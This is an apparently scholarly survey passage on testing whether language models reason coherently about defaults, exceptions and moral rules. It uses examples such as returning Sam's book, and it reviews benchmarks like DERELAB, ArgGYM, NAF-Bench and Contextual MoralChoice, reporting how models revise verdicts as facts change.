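*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests seven moral principles and allows for randomness in models' answers. Let Pxy be the probability that a model judges violating principle x to be worse than violating principle y. A ranking fits if Pxy is at least λ whenever x ranks above y. λ is 1/2 in the weaker version of the test and 9/10 in the stricter one. A model that puts the hospital visit before the promise in 60% of runs could pass the weaker version but not the stricter one.

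One mistake can create a cycle, so it also helps to measure how close a model comes to having a ranking. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) does this for moral preferences in general. It calculates how closely each model's choices fit one stable set of preferences, and compares the result with that for random choices from the same options.

Comparing pairs of duties is not enough when a fact, such as Sam's extension, removes a reason instead of outweighing it. The tester can then try every ranking of a given set of rules, have the solver compute the verdicts for all 48 combinations under each, and keep the ranking whose verdicts match the model's most often. Even seven rules have only 5,040 strict rankings. But the best of that many rankings will fit partly by luck, so the tester should choose it using some of the cases and check it on the others.

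What we rank also matters. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) calculates how often models favour one value over another, such as care over fairness, across dilemmas of varying complexity. A model may have good reason to favour different values in different dilemmas, since one may involve a small kindness and a serious injustice, and another the reverse. We could allow for this by ranking narrower rules, such as separate rules for trivial and solemn promises. But if we keep dividing rules until each case has its own, some ranking will fit any set of verdicts, so finding one won't be evidence of coherence.

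A model can have a ranking and still give wrong verdicts. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing models with theorems from decision theory that show that choices satisfy certain conditions exactly when some objective could explain them. If a model passes, no further test of rationality on the same answers could fail it, but its objective might still be a bad one. The search for cycles has the same limitation, since a model that always put keeping a promise before saving a drowning child would pass.

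### Tests that need no reference verdict

Some demands on revision apply whatever the correct verdicts are. The simplest is order invariance, which requires the same verdict for the same facts in any order. For example, we can tell a model that Sam stole the book, that its cover is blue and that Sam extended the deadline in six different orders, and its most frequent verdict should be the same in all of them. If we give the facts one at a time in a conversation, we should compare only the final verdicts, because the earlier ones depend on different facts. If the facts include (a) and (b), the description also has to say when each happened. A model that always answers "obligatory" would pass this test.

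Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) proposed more general conditions in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*. They write α |~ β for "if α, normally β" and regard five conditions as the minimum for a logic of such statements.

- Reflexivity: α |~ α.
- Left logical equivalence: if α and β are logically equivalent, the same conclusions follow from both.
- Right weakening: if α |~ β, and β logically implies γ, then α |~ γ.
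- Cut: if α |~ β, and α together with β |~ γ, then α |~ γ.
- Cautious monotony: if α |~ β and α |~ γ, then α together with β |~ γ.

Order invariance is a special case of left logical equivalence, since "α and β" is equivalent to "β and α". Kraus and colleagues point out that, given their other conditions, they need to assume only this special case. Cut and cautious monotony together mean that learning something you already expected leaves your conclusions unchanged.

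To test cautious monotony, we could tell a model that you promised to return Sam's book today, then ask in separate sessions whether Sam is probably expecting it and whether you ought to return it. If the model answers yes to both, we add that Sam is expecting the book and ask again whether you ought to return it. The answer should still be yes. The added statement must be something the model has answered is probably true, not just something that ought to happen, so we could not add that you returned the book.

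Small violations of this condition may be harmless. Kraus and colleagues note that it can fail if "normally" means that a probability is above some threshold. Suppose a model answers yes only when it is at least 90% confident. Out of 100 cases like yours, Sam is expecting the book in 90, you ought to return it in 90, and both are true in 80. The model answers yes to both questions. But you ought to return the book in only 80 of the 90 cases in which Sam is expecting it, or 89%, so the model no longer answers yes once we add that Sam is expecting it, even though its probabilities are consistent. A large shift in verdict probability is therefore better evidence of incoherence than a flip.

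Rational monotony is a stronger condition. It requires that if α |~ γ, and α does not lead you to expect that β is false, then α ∧ β |~ γ. *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* defends it on the ground that you should not have to withdraw a conclusion when you learn something you had no reason to rule out. Suppose a model's verdict is that you ought to return the book, and its answers leave open whether Sam owns a second copy. If we add that Sam does, the verdict should stay the same.

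Rational monotony constrains what a model presumes as well as its verdicts. Learning that Sam stole the book should remove the duty to return it to him, but a model that drops the duty satisfies the condition only if it had already presumed that Sam did not steal the book. A model that says it cannot tell whether Sam is a thief, and later drops the duty on learning that he is, violates the condition. It may only have been unwilling to guess without evidence.

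The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rational monotony as more controversial than cautious monotony, and cites a counterexample by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. We can adapt it to three borrowed books. You think the red book is Ann's and the green and blue books are Bob's. You learn that the red and green books have the same owner. You no longer know who owns those two, but you still think that the blue one is Bob's and that you ought to return it to him. Then you learn that the red and blue books have the same owner. You had no reason to rule this out, because the red book might have been Bob's. But now all three belong to one person, who could be either Ann or Bob, so you should not simply hand the blue book to Bob. Withdrawing the verdict is reasonable, although rational monotony forbids it.

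Human reasoning gives these conditions some support. *An empirical test for patterns of nonmonotonic inference* reports that participants' inferences were consistent with most of the conditions it could test, including cautious monotony, but the cut condition failed for one of two kinds of content.

Default logic itself can violate cautious monotony. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, presents an example by the logician David Makinson, which we can fill in with Sam's book. Sam lent you the book, and there are two unranked rules:

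1. If someone lent you a book, then by default it is theirs.
2. If the book is either Sam's or the library's, then by default it is not Sam's.

Initially, only the first rule can apply, so you conclude that the book is Sam's. It follows that the book is Sam's or the library's, which is the premise of the second rule. But that rule cannot apply, because its conclusion contradicts what you have already concluded. The book is therefore Sam's in the only extension.

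Now someone tells you that the book is Sam's or the library's. You had already concluded this, but now that it is a given fact, you can apply the second rule first. That gives a second extension in which the book is the library's. If you accept only what all extensions share, you can no longer conclude that the book is Sam's, or that you ought to return it to him.

Antoniou doubts that this is a defect worth repairing. Your earlier conclusion that the book was Sam's or the library's depended on assuming that it was Sam's. A fact does not depend on any assumption, so it may be reasonable to treat facts and conclusions differently. Default logic can store the conclusion and its assumptions as a new default rule without changing the extensions. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* observes that Reiter's logic remains popular although it fails both cautious and rational monotony.

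Verdicts derived from default logic can violate cautious monotony, so a tester who uses them as the reference cannot count every violation as an error. The solver can identify the cases where the reference verdicts violate it, and the tester can leave those out. A tester who wants to require cautious monotony everywhere needs a different logic, such as the one in *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025), which provably satisfies the conditions of Kraus and colleagues for any consistent set of rules.

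## How models reason when the rules and exceptions are stated

By autumn 2026, the strongest models made almost no logical errors on short problems that state the default rules and exceptions. Errors were still common on longer problems. Many of the published failures come from older or smaller models.

One of the first such benchmarks was LogicNMR, which Xiu and colleagues published in 2022. It contains explicit default rules and a series of updates. Language models trained on similar examples got more than 94% of the answers right, but did much worse when the problems differed from those examples. LogicNMR is now too easy to distinguish between good models. Deveci and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scores 94.1% without extra training. In 2024, *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* reported preliminary experiments with ChatGPT.

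### Missing an exception

In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, James Kirkpatrick and Rachel Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. One of the simplest patterns includes the exception as a premise. If birds fly, Tweety is a bird and Tweety does not fly, can we reasonably infer that Tweety flies? The models answered correctly 87% of the time on average. Across the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96% and GPT-4 about 94%, while seven models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

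Many of these models seemed to have trouble telling defaults from universal rules. The default "cats are cute" allows for a few ugly cats, so it does not deductively follow that Chuck the cat is cute. The models answered questions of this form correctly only 25% of the time on average, compared with 75% when the rule was "all cats are cute" and the conclusion did follow. They may have treated the default as a universal rule, or they may just have tended to answer yes.

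Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11 percentage points among models that scored above 75% without it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that, in some of the written reasoning, models treated an exception as a counterexample that refuted the rule. But these were models from 2024 or earlier, and longer reasoning usually helps newer ones.

Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, tested whether models can judge how a new fact affects confidence in a conclusion. Suppose cats sleep in trees, cheetahs are cats, and a wumox (an invented animal) is a cheetah. Learning that cheetahs do not sleep in trees weakens the conclusion that wumoxes do. The benchmark has about 95,000 questions like this. The best of 12 models scored about 0.64 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Models generally handled facts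 that strengthen a conclusion better than facts that weaken it.

Some of the reference answers come from psychology rather than logic. Learning that koalas also sleep in trees counts as strengthening the conclusion about wumoxes, because people find varied evidence more convincing. No rule in the example connects koalas with wumoxes, so a default logic would treat the fact as irrelevant, and a model that did the same would lose marks.

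The clearest evidence that models miss exceptions comes from *DERELAB*, the benchmark in which Sadhu and colleagues add one fact at a time to a conversation. They ran 900 conversations containing 18,390 questions with each of nine models. Some conversations used chains of default rules, and others used hierarchies in which a subclass normally inherits its parent class's properties. The table gives the bias gap between confirming and defeating facts for some of the models.

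| Model | Bias gap, default rules | Bias gap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, not in a reasoning mode | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after about 97% of confirming facts but only 3.5% of defeating ones. It almost never withdrew a conclusion it had accepted. In our example, this would be like still answering that you must return the book to Sam after being told that he stole it.

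Some models recognised that a fact counted against the conclusion but still kept the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of defeating facts as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20% of the time. It usually revised its answer later, and kept its first answer throughout in only 2% of the sequences in which the right answer changed, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1.

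The labels are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the fact before asking about the conclusion, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at labelling defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%. Asking in this order also raised the bias gap for Qwen3-32B without thinking from 0.67 to 0.82.

Thinking nearly removed the bias in Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a large gap. Two reasoning configurations are too few to show how reasoning models behave in general, and the experiment included none of the leading models of late 2026. The problem persists at least among small recent models. Deveci and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on Belief-R, an older benchmark for whether a model revises a conclusion when new evidence arrives. The model almost never did so when it should have, even after they had trained it on formal arguments.

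### Drawing exceptions too widely or too narrowly

If heavy blocks are normally on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table, we should still conclude that B is. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that the 28 models they tested drew such conclusions only 59% of the time on average, compared with 80% when the question mentioned no exception. GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) did no better than guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse. A model that reasoned this way about promises might conclude that because Sam has let you keep his book, you needn't keep your promise to return Ann's.

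Some hesitation about block B is understandable. As Thomason noted about birds that cannot fly, an exception may also be evidence against the rule.

In *DERELAB*, some facts concerned a different branch of the hierarchy and should not have changed the answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of them, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so after fewer than 1%. A model that never changed its answer would also avoid these errors, but GPT-5.1's bias gap was much smaller on inheritance than on default rules, so it was probably not just keeping the same answer every time.

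Writing an exception is harder than applying one. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested eleven models on 600 problems. Each problem described several small worlds, each containing about ten objects, and a default rule that some of the objects broke. The model had to write one condition identifying the exceptions, so that the rule held for all other objects in every world. The condition also had to exempt as few objects as possible, since exempting everything would make the rule hold trivially. Some problems left certain facts unknown.

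For 99% of problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a condition that worked in all the worlds it had seen. Its conditions exempted about one more object per world than the minimum. On new worlds generated in the same way, only 62% of its conditions worked, and those that did exempted about two more objects than the minimum. The minimum is hard to match because a solver can choose the exceptions separately for each world, while the model has to find one condition for all of them.

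GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake. It exempted only 0.4 more objects per world than necessary, but its conditions were more than four times as long as Opus 4.6's, and only 25% of them worked on new worlds. Many apparently described the particular objects GPT-5.4 had seen. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote short conditions, and 82% of them worked on new worlds, the best result of any model.

*DeFAb* accepts exceptions that are too narrow, but it detects exceptions that are too wide. When Cooper and colleagues deliberately wrote overly general exceptions for its 36 revision tasks, their program rejected 34 of them. None of the correctly formatted revisions from the six models they tested removed a prediction that should have stayed. In the other 300 tasks, models supply a missing fact or rule, so high overall scores mostly reflect abilities other than writing exceptions.

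### Applying the wrong priority

Even small models now do well when a problem states which of two sources to trust. Qwen3.5-4B scores 92.8% on BoardgameQA, a 2023 benchmark in which stated preferences settle contradictions. Harder problems involve chains of rules whose steps have different strengths.

*ArgGYM* contains 1,440 such problems, written in formal notation and divided into twelve tasks. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families, but no Claude or proprietary OpenAI models. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0% and Qwen3.5-27B 39.3%.

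Each problem requires comparing arguments either by their last step or by their weakest step, the two standards that gave different answers about whether to stay with your grandmother or keep your promise to be home by six. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 93% of the last-step problems and 72% of the weakest-step problems. Qwen3.5-27B solved 50% and 29%.

The two groups contained different problems, so the gap might not be due to the standard. Deveci and colleagues checked this on one task by giving Qwen3.5-4B the same problems under both standards. On one set of 60 problems, the model got 17% right using the weakest step and 27% using the last. It also did better using the last step on another set, but the difference was small enough to be chance. On some other tasks DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better using the weakest step, so neither standard is harder for every model.

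In one task, the model sees which conclusions should hold and has to add priorities that produce them. When the problems compared arguments by their weakest step, no model solved more than 27% of them, and most solved almost none. These problems all required ranking one premise above another, not just one rule above another. Inferring the ranking behind a set of moral verdicts would be a similar task for a model.

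Models also had trouble explaining why a conclusion failed. In the diagnosis task, Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 94% of the partial credit but gave a completely correct answer only 57.5% of the time. So a model that gives the right verdict in case (a) may still be wrong about what defeated the promise.

### Restoring a defeated conclusion

None of these benchmarks scores reinstatement separately. The closest evidence comes from an *ArgGYM* task in which the model must say whether each claim stands, falls or remains undecided after all attacks and counterattacks. The scoring follows Prakken's side of the dispute about reinstatement.

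Qwen3.5-27B gave completely correct answers 72.5% of the time on the simplest third of these problems but only 10% of the time on the most complex third, where it still earned 84.5% of the partial credit. The complex problems have longer chains of reasoning and more arguments attacking and defending each claim, so we can't tell how many of the errors involved reinstatement. Deveci and colleagues found that wrong answers were associated with longer chains and with claims that should have remained undecided, but not with the number of claims in the question.

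In another task, the model has to defend a claim by changing the rules so that the claim holds again. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on newly generated problems, rewarding correct answers. Afterwards it solved about nine in ten of the defence problems. Its average on the six tasks that involve changing a theory rose from 24% to 80%, but its average on the six that involve analysing or formalising one rose only from 16% to 27%. So a model can learn to restore a conclusion without becoming much better at recognising when a conclusion already holds again.

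The training also did little to improve reasoning in ordinary language. Scores on BoardgameQA and LogicNMR rose by just over a percentage point. On another benchmark, LogicBench, accuracy on questions about priority fell by 6 points.

### Following the stated reading

When default logic gives two extensions or none, a test has to say how to read the result. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models follow such an instruction. Its benchmark, NAF-Bench, uses rules in which "not" means "there is no proof that".

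Suppose Ann goes to the party if Bob doesn't, and Bob goes if Ann doesn't. There are two consistent outcomes, which play the role of extensions. Only Ann goes in one and only Bob goes in the other, so the rules don't determine whether Ann goes.

- If one consistent outcome is enough, yes.
- If she must go in every consistent outcome, no.
- On a three-valued reading, the answer is undefined.
- On a reading that follows a step-by-step search for a proof, the search never ends.

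Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly every time on a set of 120 logic programs, under all four readings. OpenAI's older o4-mini made most of its errors on problems whose correct answer was "undefined". It identified the rules as circular but then treated the claim as false. Its accuracy on the three-valued reading was 81%.

Three smaller open models did much worse. Depending on the reading, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored between 59% and 74%, DeepSeek-R1 32B between 31% and 72%, and Llama 3 8B between 31% and 67%. Making the problems longer had little effect. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 did well when all four readings agreed and badly when they didn't, so their main difficulty was applying the reading. All three models improved when they only had to translate the problem and a solver did the reasoning.

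Bao and colleagues also gave the models the same problems without naming a reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers to all 120. They gave a definite answer only if there was at least one consistent outcome and all the outcomes agreed, and otherwise responded that the answer couldn't be determined. This is a sensible policy, but it matches none of the four readings. A tester who adopted one of those readings without stating it would count some of these answers as errors.

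### Answers that change with the wording

The first version of *DeFAb*, published in June 2026, suggested that even leading models' performance depended heavily on wording. Cooper and colleagues reported that the best model reached 65% at most, and 23.5% on a worst-case score over four wordings of each problem. In October they replaced these results with a new evaluation that used different tasks and two prompt styles. The table shows how many of the 336 tasks each model solved.

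| Model | Direct prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 336 | 336 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 336 | 336 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 133 | 336 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 306 | 244 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 273 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 205 | 99 |

The large differences between the two columns come mostly from the form of the answers. All 203 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's failed answers did not meet the format requirements, and nearly all of Kimi K2.6's reached the length limit. The tasks changed between June and October, so the two sets of results don't show how much models improved.

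NAF-Bench provides stronger evidence that wording affects models' answers. Bao and colleagues presented the same rules in four different orders, which should make no difference. Each of the three open models changed its answer on 54% to 67% of the problems. The researchers ran these models at temperature 0, where repeated answers should vary little, so random variation probably explains few of the changes. The rate was 15% for o4-mini, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing the story around the rules, for example from sensor alarms to audits, also changed the open models' answers on 23% to 41% of problems.

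Older models had similar problems with order. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that a GPT-4 Turbo model from 2023 scored below chance on one pattern when the fact about the individual came before the general rule.

### Inferences about duties

The benchmarks so far mostly concern animals, objects or abstract symbols. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning about duties. Each question asks whether a conclusion follows from one or two premises, and none adds a fact that would overturn the conclusion. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4.

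If an act is obligatory, it is permitted. Equivalently, if an act is not permitted, it is not obligatory. A consistent reasoner therefore accepts both inferences or neither. Most of the models tended to accept the second and reject the first. For example, GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health".

That answer is reasonable if "can choose to" means that the act is optional, which is how GPT-4o explained its answer. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency often comes from how a question expresses permission. A test of case (f) could cause the same confusion if it asked whether you "can choose to" return Sam's book.

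The right answer for another inference pattern depends on whether the prompt states all the rules. For example, a prompt might state that Mia must submit assignments if she is a first-year student and that she is not one, then ask whether it follows that she need not submit them. The reference answer is no because another rule might require her to, and GPT-4o did poorly on questions of this kind. But if the prompt contains every relevant rule, defeasible deontic logic refutes the duty because no rule supports it. A tester therefore needs to tell the model whether the list of rules is complete.

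The content of a rule also affected whether models applied it correctly. On the single-premise questions, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the statements fitted common sense and 72% when they contradicted it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". We should expect a similar drop in a stated-rule test that ranks keeping a promise above saving a drowning child, at least for models of GPT-4o's generation.

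## How models' moral verdicts respond to relevant new facts

The benchmarks that state their rules compare models' answers with what a logic implies, but few of their problems involve moral questions. Most studies of moral verdicts compare models with people, not with a theory. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have scored models' moral verdicts against an explicit default or deontic theory as the facts of a case change. Sadhu and colleagues come closest in method, because they use a solver to work out the right answer after each new fact, but their problems use invented words. Ozeki and colleagues tested inferences about duties, but never added a fact that would overturn one.

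We can still learn from the moral studies how much a model's verdict changes when the model is given a relevant fact, and whether people's verdicts change the same way.

### Facts that strengthen or weaken a norm

*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) brought defeasible reasoning into research on language models. Part of its dataset starts from about 10,000 everyday norms, such as "You should help your family with funeral expenses". The researchers asked paid workers to continue each norm with "especially if" and with "unless". For the funeral norm, workers wrote "especially if" your family has asked you to chip in, and "unless" you are not financially stable enough to help.

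A fact is a strengthener if a person who learned it would probably think the statement more likely to be true, and a weakener if they would probably think it less likely.

In 2020, a small model called RoBERTa could already tell the two apart almost as well as people could. After training on the data, it labelled 86.2% of the facts about norms correctly, compared with 87.6% for people. But it still got 71.6% right when it was given only the added fact, without the norm, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common label. Some of its success therefore came from patterns in how workers wrote the two kinds of sentence.

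Writing such facts was harder for the models. People accepted 68% of the facts that GPT-2 XL wrote about norms, and 87% of those that people wrote. When asked to strengthen the claim that it is wrong to kill an animal, one model wrote that you are trying to save the life of a child. For about a third of the norms, GPT-2 offered the same sentence as both a strengthener and a weakener.

These labels differ from a logic's verdicts, as Sam's book shows.

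| Added fact | Likely label | Duty to return the book today |
|---|---|---|
| Sam needs it for an exam | Strengthener | Stays |
| Sam has a second copy | Weakener | Stays |
| Only you can save a drowning child | Weakener | Outweighed |
| Sam extends the deadline | Weakener | Removed |
| The cover is blue | Neither | Stays |

The label "weakener" covers facts that leave the verdict unchanged, facts that outweigh the duty and facts that remove it. A model could therefore label every fact correctly and still keep a verdict that it should withdraw, as GPT-5-mini often did in *DERELAB*. The classification task also has no label for an irrelevant fact like the blue cover. Each item adds only one fact to a norm, so the data cannot be used to test whether a model restores a duty when a lifeguard reaches the child first.

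The standard also differs, because a logic's verdict follows from stated rules, whereas these labels record what workers thought would sway a reader. Rudinger and colleagues warn that the data on norms is subjective, often depends on culture, and describes norms without prescribing them.

### When people accept breaking a rule

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked models for verdicts on 148 short cases collected from psychology experiments. Each case is about whether someone may break one of three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a particular summer camp. The reference answer is the one most participants gave. For example, 88% of participants would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar go to the front of the line, but only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three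 hours do so.

The pool cases are the most useful here because their descriptions include the camp's reason for the rule. In some cases the splashing would ruin children's paintings in a nearby art tent, and in others the noise would distract the children. If there is no art class today, the reason no longer applies, which is undercutting defeat. If a bee is attacking a child who needs to get into the water quickly, the reason still applies but something more urgent outweighs it, which is rebutting defeat.

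Some facts affect the verdict under only one of the two reasons for the rule. One child is so small that she makes a big splash but no loud noise. When the rule was there to protect the paintings, only 32% of participants thought it was okay for her to cannonball. If the rule had been there to prevent noise, the same fact would have been a good reason for an exception. Someone could write these cases as a default theory with few rules, though Jin and colleagues did not.

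The tested models, all from 2022 or earlier, mostly gave the same answer whatever the facts. The right answer was to refuse the exception in 61% of cases, so a model that always refused would score 61%. InstructGPT, the strongest general model in the comparison, scored 64%, and nearly all its errors came from wrongly refusing exceptions. ALBERT, an older model, allowed every exception and scored 39%.

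Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer questions before giving its verdict, including what the rule is for and who would gain or lose. Accuracy rose only to 66%, an increase well within the variation between different wordings of the prompt. But the errors became more balanced, with 67% now coming from sticking to the rule. The F1 score, which here reflects performance on both answers, rose from 54 to 64 out of 100.

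InstructGPT's explanations suggest why it missed exceptions. In 79% of them, it quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. It sometimes judged that children may not cannonball even when there was no art class to disturb. It performed at about chance level on questions about whether an act fitted the purpose of a rule, so it lacked an ability it would need to recognise undercutting.

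### Asking for the missing fact

ClarifyDelphi was trained to generate questions about facts that could change a verdict, such as who you offered the coffee to. To test the questions, Pyatkin and colleagues asked people to judge a situation, then think of one answer to the question that would support their judgement and one that would flip it. This measures a change of verdict more directly than the label "weakener" does.

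People could think of both kinds of answer for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37% for a system that always asked "why". Asking about reasons for acting is evidently useful, but sometimes another fact matters more. For example, a good question about the norm that your children should be your first priority is how old they are.

The comparison also showed that the facts that change a model's judgement can differ from those people think are relevant. Another system generated many questions for each situation and chose the one whose hypothetical answers made Delphi's judgements differ most. Answers to its questions flipped Delphi's judgement 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. Choosing facts because they change a model's judgement may partly select for the model's mistakes.

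In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had models write the facts themselves and explain why each one matters. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable in a field of dry grass, because it is likely to burn out of control there. Their dataset, δ-Rules-of-Thumb, has 1.2 million entries covering 115,000 actions, made up of about 578,000 contexts and an explanation for each.

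GPT-3 produced the first examples, and the better ones were used to train a much smaller model. That model wrote more examples, a second model trained on human ratings removed the poor ones, and the process was repeated. People judged 86% of a sample of the final contexts valid, so a tester who uses the dataset unchecked should expect roughly one item in seven to be invalid.

Rudinger and colleagues (2020) call a fact a strengthener if it supports the *norm*, whereas Rao and colleagues (2023) call a context strengthening if it makes the *action* more acceptable. For the norm that it is wrong to yell at a friend, the fact that your friend is about to step in front of a car is a weakener under the 2020 definition, because it undermines the norm, but a strengthening context under the 2023 definition, because it makes yelling more acceptable. Anyone who combines the two datasets has to reverse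 the labels in one of them for norms that condemn an action.

Neither label determines the verdict. For example, a motive of revenge makes setting a fire less acceptable, but the act was already wrong if the building belonged to somebody else. Some contexts also combine facts that would normally have opposite effects, such as camping in a field of dry grass. The label then applies to the combination and doesn't show which fact had the greater effect or why. The written explanations could help, since a tester could check whether each one includes the rule that a formal theory uses.

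### Added consequences, suffering and family ties

The most detailed study of how far models' verdicts move is by Sauter and Schirmer. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 base dilemmas, each with a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it. In one of them, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They changed the dilemmas in up to three ways:

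- The consequences version adds a benefit of breaking the rule. Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The emotional version describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. The hostages' screams and pleas for help come through on a recording.
- The relationship version makes the hostages your family.

Not every change made sense for every dilemma, so there are 269 consequences versions, 138 emotional ones and 178 relationship ones.

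They tested 22 models, with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the newest. In the base dilemmas, 19 of the 22 usually preferred to follow the rule, and newer models from most companies did so more firmly. With very few exceptions, the changes to these dilemmas made models more willing to break the rule. Most average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Overall, added consequences had the largest effect, followed by emotion and then relationships, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotion and relationships.

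The effect depended on the rule. Added consequences raised the probability of breaking a promise by 13 points on average, though only 12 dilemmas of that kind were about promises. They raised the probability of cheating by less than one point.

Sauter and Schirmer found no sign that models that firmly follow rules move less than others. They fitted a line relating each model's average probability of breaking the rule before and after a change. A slope of 1 would mean that the change adds the same amount for every model, and a slope below 1 would mean that firmer models move more. The slopes were 1.07 for consequences, 0.87 for emotion and 0.89 for relationships. With only 22 models, these estimates are rough. The slope for emotion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.02, so firmer models might move somewhat more than the others or about the same.

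Some shifts were large enough to reverse verdicts that had not been close. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were nearly undecided on few of the base dilemmas, yet their verdicts often flipped when the consequences or emotions changed. Sauter and Schirmer also let two models reason before answering, which made little difference. GPT-5.1's average shifts changed by at most 1.5 points. Qwen3-8B's response to added consequences fell from 17.5 points to 11.6, but its other shifts barely changed.

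### Whether people move the same way

Sauter and Schirmer also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each dilemma. The table gives average shifts towards breaking the rule, in percentage points. The models' figures come from 108 dilemmas that had all three versions, so comparing the pattern within each row is safer than comparing the figures in a column.

| | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
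|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

People's verdicts shifted most when the person affected was close to them, and least when the description spelled out the consequences. This order is uncertain because the margins of error overlap a good deal, ranging from 5 to 19 points for relationships and from 4 to 13 for consequences. The instructions may also have contributed, since telling participants to go with their gut feeling probably favours emotion and family over calculation. Most participants were under 35 and from Europe.

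The models that agreed most with people on the base dilemmas were not always the ones whose verdicts shifted most like people's. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the base dilemmas, the most of any model, and its shifts correlated moderately with people's. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed on only 35% but followed people's shifts more closely for both consequences and emotion. GPT-5.1 agreed on 45%, and its shifts were almost unrelated to people's.

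These correlations are weak evidence, however. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 before we can distinguish it from chance, and only six of the 66 that Sauter and Schirmer report do so. The survey is also noisy. If participants were spread evenly, about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so chance alone would typically change the measured shift for a single dilemma by about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Even a model whose verdicts shifted exactly as people's do would therefore correlate only modestly with the survey results.

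People and models differed more clearly in some individual dilemmas. When the description stressed the agony of someone asking for help to die, people moved towards helping, but most models did not. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to stand down while civilians were at risk, all three changes shifted people's verdicts a lot but hardly affected the models' verdicts. Some models were more responsive than people in a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, reversing their verdict completely where people shifted moderately.

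### Movement is not the same as correct revision

A shift towards breaking the rule could be right or wrong, and Contextual MoralChoice was not designed to test which. In the hostage case, suppose our theory has one rule against killing and another, of higher priority, for saving the hostages' lives. Both rules already apply in the base case. Adding the hostages' screams triggers no new rule and does not change the ranking, so the verdict should stay the same, and a shift towards killing would be unjustified. A different theory might include a rule about relieving terror, but that rule should already have counted in the base case, where the hostages are presumably terrified too.

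The consequences version is harder to judge. Sauter and Schirmer meant it to state the benefits of breaking the rule without changing the outcomes. If a model had already assumed those benefits, cautious monotony implies that mentioning them should not change its verdict. But in the hostage case, preventing the gang's further crimes looks like a new benefit, which might reasonably count in favour of killing the leader.

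The relationship version replaces "a group of hostages" with "your family", so it compares two cases rather than adding a fact to one. Moral theories disagree about whether the two cases should get the same verdict. An impartial theory requires the same verdict for family and strangers, while a theory with special duties to relatives can require different ones, and how much they differ depends on how the theory ranks those duties.

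Sauter and Schirmer caution against treating human judgement as the ideal for models, partly because people's preference for those close to them may be a bias. They leave open how sensitive models should be to the circumstances of a case. A legal system might need to treat like cases alike, while a personal assistant might need to take more account of the user's situation.

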